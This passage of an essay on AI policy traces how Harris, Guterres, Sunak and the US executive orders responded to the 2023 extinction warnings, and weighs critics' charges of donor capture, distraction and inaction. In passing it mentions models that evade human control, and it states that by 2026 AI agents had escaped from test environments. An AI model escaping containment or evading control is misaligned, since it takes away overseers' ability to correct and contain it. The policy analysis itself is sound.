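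This definition is strange, because a weapon can kill millions of people without threatening humanity's existence, and it is hard to see how a cyberattack alone could threaten it. All the existential threats Harris described involved people who intended harm. She left out loss of control, the danger that Hinton had spent the spring describing and that Sunak had singled out six days earlier. Biden's order, which she praised in the same speech, did at least mention models that evade human control.

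She then said that other threats were already causing harm and that to many people these "also feel existential". When a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She suggested that disinformation was existential for democracy. AI safety therefore had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", she said.

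Harris's appeal for sympathy works well, but she changed the meaning of "existential" halfway through, from what might end humanity to what might ruin a life. The second meaning is broad enough to include a house fire. She gave no reason to think that extinction was unlikely, or that work to prevent it would take anything away from the old man in her example. Her conclusion that governments should deal with both kinds of danger was reasonable and did not depend on the second meaning.

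The widening was deliberate. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, relayed a White House official's explanation that many people in the debate wanted an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, and that Harris often responded by asking "existential to whom?" She used her visit to argue for attention to present harms, the same week Sunak hosted international talks on frontier AI. Sunak seemed not to mind, and called her speech "incredibly significant" when they met at Downing Street that evening.

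Harris also announced an American AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing models, and $200 million from ten philanthropies for causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

### Revocation, and the testing arrangements of 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting requirements, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

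Federal interest in examining models before release returned in 2026, this time with a focus on cyber capabilities. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. Biden's definition had also covered weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety to AI security, and warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

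The law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order a notable departure for a deregulatory administration and links it to models that can find serious software flaws by themselves. Officials were reacting to something AI could already do, so scientists' fears from 2023 had little influence on the order.

The government soon used compulsory measures alongside the voluntary scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government was now licensing models in practice. In 2023 Altman had favoured government licences for the largest models, but Biden had not required them.

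### Guterres's June briefing

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the extinction statement on 12 June 2023, at a press conference about hate and lies on social media. He said the alarm over generative AI was "deafening", and loudest from the people who had designed it. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he added that scientists and experts had described AI as "an existential threat to humanity", on a par with nuclear war.

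Like Sunak, Guterres had turned a claim about priorities into one about the size of the threat. He also left out the mention of pandemics. "We must take those warnings seriously," he said, but the arrival of generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage digital technology was already doing. He spent the rest of his statement on that damage and on a voluntary code of conduct for governments, platforms and advertisers.

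The reporters were more interested in the extinction statement. One asked Guterres for his own assessment of AI, and he said the central question for him was "the possible removal of human agency". He said the world had to deal with current harms and also prevent AI from becoming "a monster that nobody will be able to control." No British or American leader used such strong language about loss of control that year.

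Guterres had long held part of this view. At the same press conference he recalled his repeated calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that can kill "without human agency". He used the phrase "human agency" for both these weapons and the monster, but the two problems differ. People choose to hand over a decision to an autonomous weapon, and a treaty could forbid them to. The monster would be a system that people had tried and failed to control, so a treaty against giving up control would not help much.

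Another reporter asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together over the statement. Guterres said he would not compete with the summit Britain had already announced. He planned an advisory body on AI and said he would look favourably on an agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He liked that agency's combination of solid expertise and some regulatory powers, but stressed that only member states could create a new agency. OpenAI's leaders had suggested the same model three weeks earlier, and Altman had recently met Guterres's senior managers.

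### From the Security Council to a scientific panel

On 18 July Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, said that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" ahead, and that failing to act would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations. He dropped his earlier comparison with nuclear war and his caveat about distraction, but still spent far longer on terrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance than on existential risks.

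He now offered three models for a new UN body: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research and has no regulatory power. He also gave a good reason to doubt the atomic energy model. AI tools, unlike nuclear material, "can be moved around the world leaving very little trace", and private companies lead their development. Inspectors can find missing uranium by weighing what remains, but a similar check would not reveal that a model had been copied, because the original stays intact.

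In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament and credited it to AI developers, academics and other experts. She proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the climate panel. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, which it had begun in 2021.

The UN's advisory body also favored the climate model. Guterres appointed it in October 2023, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The members considered an agency with powers of verification and enforcement but did not recommend one at that stage. They thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

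Member states endorsed the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, despite American opposition. The experts summarise evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year without telling governments what to do. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026.

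Neither the Compact nor the 2025 resolution mentions human extinction. The experts can study loss of control, since it is a risk of AI, but the Assembly limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military matters. That excludes the autonomous weapons Guterres had been trying to ban since before the scientists' warnings.

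## The charge that alarm swayed governments

Critics made four accusations about how governments took up the warnings, often in the same article: that a few rich donors had captured policy, that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, that such talk served the AI companies' commercial interests, and that Sunak had announced a grave danger and then done little about it. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) made the first accusation most bluntly: "The weirdos have captured Westminster." Each accusation needs different evidence, and some are hard to reconcile. If people frightened of extinction had taken over British policy, it is hard to explain why they got so little regulation.

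### Capture by a donor network

Politico published the best-known investigations. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke wrote about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's plans, and in October Brendan Bordelon wrote about similar influence in Washington. Both articles focused on people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing human extinction.

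Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It funded the fellows through a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

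Open Philanthropy had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety some months before the extinction statement, and more than $15 million to RAND, a large think tank, in the spring of 2023. Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies too. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board.

Bordelon documented who paid the fellows and where they worked, but the claim that they were steering lawmakers away from present harms came mostly from critics, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its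 interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it expected no particular worldview. Several congressional offices said their own staff supervised the fellows, and one said its fellow did little work on AI policy.

The best evidence of an attempt to influence policy concerns Jeff Alstott of RAND. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people outside Congress, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the draft wasn't final. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott was already a well-known effective altruist, so the grants probably did not shape his views, but they did support an institution that helped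 people with those views be heard. Congress did not pass a licensing law.

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* went further and asserted that RAND had "heavily shaped" that order. If so, RAND most likely influenced the reporting rule for very large models. Its influence can hardly explain the much longer passages on workers, consumers and civil rights.

In Britain, The Citizens (2023), a campaigning journalism group, compiled a dossier on the taskforce's members. Byline Times published the findings in *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) two days before the summit. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its OpenAI grant. David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had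 co-founded an investment firm whose investors included two founders of DeepMind.

The Citizens concluded that such links made clear why existential risk was on the agenda, but the dates do not fit that explanation well. Sunak had announced the summit before Hogarth took over the taskforce and assembled its advisers. The case against Bengio is weaker still. The dossier lists grants from Google to his institute totalling $10 million, but these did not stop him from signing the pause letter, whose demands covered Google too.

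Clifford is a better candidate because he was involved earlier. He knew the heads of the leading AI companies well and helped design the taskforce in spring 2023, according to TIME. New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. Company heads could evidently reach the prime minister without help from a donor network.

The government did change its advisers. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, records that ministers disbanded the AI Council in July 2023 and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September. The AI minister said they wanted more agility. But the taskforce's new board was not made up only of people worried about extinction. Emran Mian, a senior official, told MPs that it included the head of GCHQ, the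 signals intelligence agency. The UK government's account of the board also names Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

The peers found "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's past investments in AI companies, his appointment and the later changes in policy. They still called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". They meant the risk that officials who know little about a technology come to depend on a narrow group of private experts. That can happen without corruption, and it seems to describe 2023 more fairly than "takeover" does. Bordelon's sources on both sides agreed that the fellows were making up for Washington's lack of technical staff.

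### Distraction from present harms

On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter about the AI summit. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations from Britain, Europe and the United States. They called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They wanted ministers to deal with "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for loans and discredited predictive policing. They also objected that workers and affected communities had little say at the summit, a complaint that did not depend on whether extinction was discussed.

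The week before the summit, Sunak praised AI tools as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". Damini Satija of Amnesty International UK said he had ignored research showing that such systems discriminate and that officials often misuse them. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that AI was "already causing problems in the present" and needed democratic regulation.

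The Lords committee agreed that the government had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow idea of AI safety. It wanted more attention to near-term risks, but also to commercial opportunities, including computing power, skills and support for new companies. Many of the letter's signatories would not have welcomed the focus on commercial opportunities.

The peers thought it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within a decade. They hoped concern would decline as understanding grew. However, one of their witnesses, Stuart Russell, said that although language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, he "could not say with any certainty" that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. By 2026, AI agents had escaped from test environments. This is far less serious than extinction, but concern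 has not faded as the peers hoped.

Joe White said that forums such as the G7 already covered present harms, but this was a weak answer to the charge because the G7's new code of conduct for AI companies was voluntary. Hassabis defended discussing extreme risks early, telling ITPro Today that "You don't want to wait till the eve of AGI." When the extinction statement came out, Hendrycks had argued that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore either present or future harms.

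Clifford and Mian answered the critics in detail a week after the summit, in evidence published as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Mian said the press had "massively oversold" the split between civil society groups and people worried about existential risk. Clifford said officials had opened one of the summit's roundtables with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. The guest list was also broader than critics feared, partly because Harris's office helped get civil society leaders invited, according to ITPro Today's source. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher who had criticised the donor network in Bordelon's report, was among those expected to attend.

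To show that worry about extinction had crowded out present harms, critics would need to name a measure that ministers dropped or delayed because of it. The most promising example came up in the same hearing, when Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked about a voluntary standard under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. Clark said that public bodies had filed only six reports in more than a year. But he pointed out that the white paper of March 2023 had not mentioned the standard. The government wrote that paper before anyone signed the extinction statement, so ministers were already neglecting present harms. The American case fits the distraction charge even less well, because five months after the statement Biden signed an order mostly about present harms.

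### Experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the distraction charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how serious they would be. The third experiment asked for all three ratings.

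As intended, the extinction headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge were right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The results below compare people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. Statistical significance is reported after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

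| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 out of 5, significant |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Seriousness −0.42 out of 10, just short of significance; likelihood +0.36 out of 10, not significant |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 out of 5, seriousness +0.11 and likelihood +0.07 out of 10, none significant |

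The fall in perceived seriousness in May is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group in June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about biased algorithms, at least in the short run. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public, not ministers. A person can worry about both problems, but a minister has a limited budget and a parliament has time for only so many bills. Venkatasubramanian made this point about Congress, where he thought reformers would "get one shot" at AI before lawmakers lost interest, a claim that no survey experiment could test.

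The public may have played little part in turning the warnings into policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Commercial interest

Talk of extinction could help AI companies. It made their products sound extraordinarily powerful and drew attention away from copyright and bias. It might also lead to licensing rules that only rich companies could afford to meet. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Lords committee that large AI businesses must not be allowed to form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative risks. The firm invests in smaller technology companies, so it also had a commercial interest.

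Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at frontier models would put costs on OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, and so help smaller competitors. Whether he was right depends on the rule. Biden's reporting threshold was so high that start-ups could ignore it, but requiring a licence for every capable model would protect companies that already had lawyers and money. OpenAI's Altman supported licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners."

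The companies' later conduct makes it less likely that they had a deliberate plan to win protective regulation. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in fifteen months. That reversal is a good reason to doubt how much he wanted regulation, and it would be strange if he had raised the alarm in order to get it.

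The charge is stronger against the British government. The New Statesman reported during the summit that Sunak wanted to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies with light regulation and public investment. A future danger that called for research suited that plan because he could take it seriously without costing any company money, whereas rules on algorithmic hiring or the use of copyrighted work would have imposed immediate costs on those companies.

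All this is little evidence of whether the warnings were true. Hinton gave up a job at Google to make his warnings. Meta's leaders dismissed the fear of extinction, but they had a commercial interest in doing so because the company gave away models that strict rules might have banned.

### Alarm without action

Tudorache complained that Sunak saw a substantial risk and did nothing about it. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, also accused Sunak of failing to match his words with action. At the Commons hearing, members of Sunak's own party pressed the government. Tracey Crouch asked why it had no AI bill, which the committee had recommended, and said that Britain seemed to be "lagging behind other jurisdictions". Clark listed what the White House was demanding of its agencies, including a chief AI officer in each within 60 days, and asked whether Britain was behind.

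Mian replied that Britain was moving very quickly on safety and that existing regulators had not shown that they lacked powers. He cited the Information Commissioner, who was already enforcing data protection law against AI developers. His answer is reasonable for present harms, but it does not address loss of control, which no existing regulator was responsible for. Mian himself said that "the gap has been on the safety side."

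Clifford said in evidence that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but that competition would now put heavy pressure on the company to release its next model early. Governments therefore needed to test models themselves. Yet when Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked about the companies' promise to allow this, he conceded that "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow." The promise was a weak safeguard, because the commercial pressure he described could also lead companies to drop it.

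The Lords committee took the same view three months later. The peers were less alarmed than Sunak and thought concerns about extinction were exaggerated, but they asked for more compulsion than he did. They wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and wrote that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve".

This accusation has the best evidence of the four, though "nothing" was an exaggeration. It proved hard to act on, however. Kyle was technology secretary from July 2024 to September 2025 but did not introduce the binding rules his party had promised.

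### The charge since 2025

In 2023 most critics who called the warnings a distraction wanted more regulation of present harms. By early 2025 the American government was using similar arguments to call for less regulation of any kind. In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing" about it. He also warned that large established companies may ask for safety rules for their own benefit. Civil society groups had said much the same to Sunak, but they had wanted him to regulate those companies.

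In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, attacked the "doomers" and their wealthy donors. That October he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic does have links to Open Philanthropy's circle, as Bordelon had shown two years earlier. But Sacks's inference that the company raised fears to hurt its rivals has the same weakness as before, because people who sincerely believed AI was dangerous would also fund research on the danger and ask for rules.

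AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) came from the other side of politics. The group, which campaigns on the harms of automated decisions, wrote that it took long-term risks seriously but would not treat artificial general intelligence as the only concern. It complained that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority, received "outsized resources" because they suited Silicon Valley's ambitions and the politics of the current US administration. This account of whom the donors serve is very hard to reconcile with that of Sacks, who belonged to that administration and regarded the same movement as an enemy.

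By April 2026, the argument was attracting election spending. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, were accusing "doomers" of holding back the country and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The super PACs' backers included Meta and OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Anthropic replied that governing AI well required more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.
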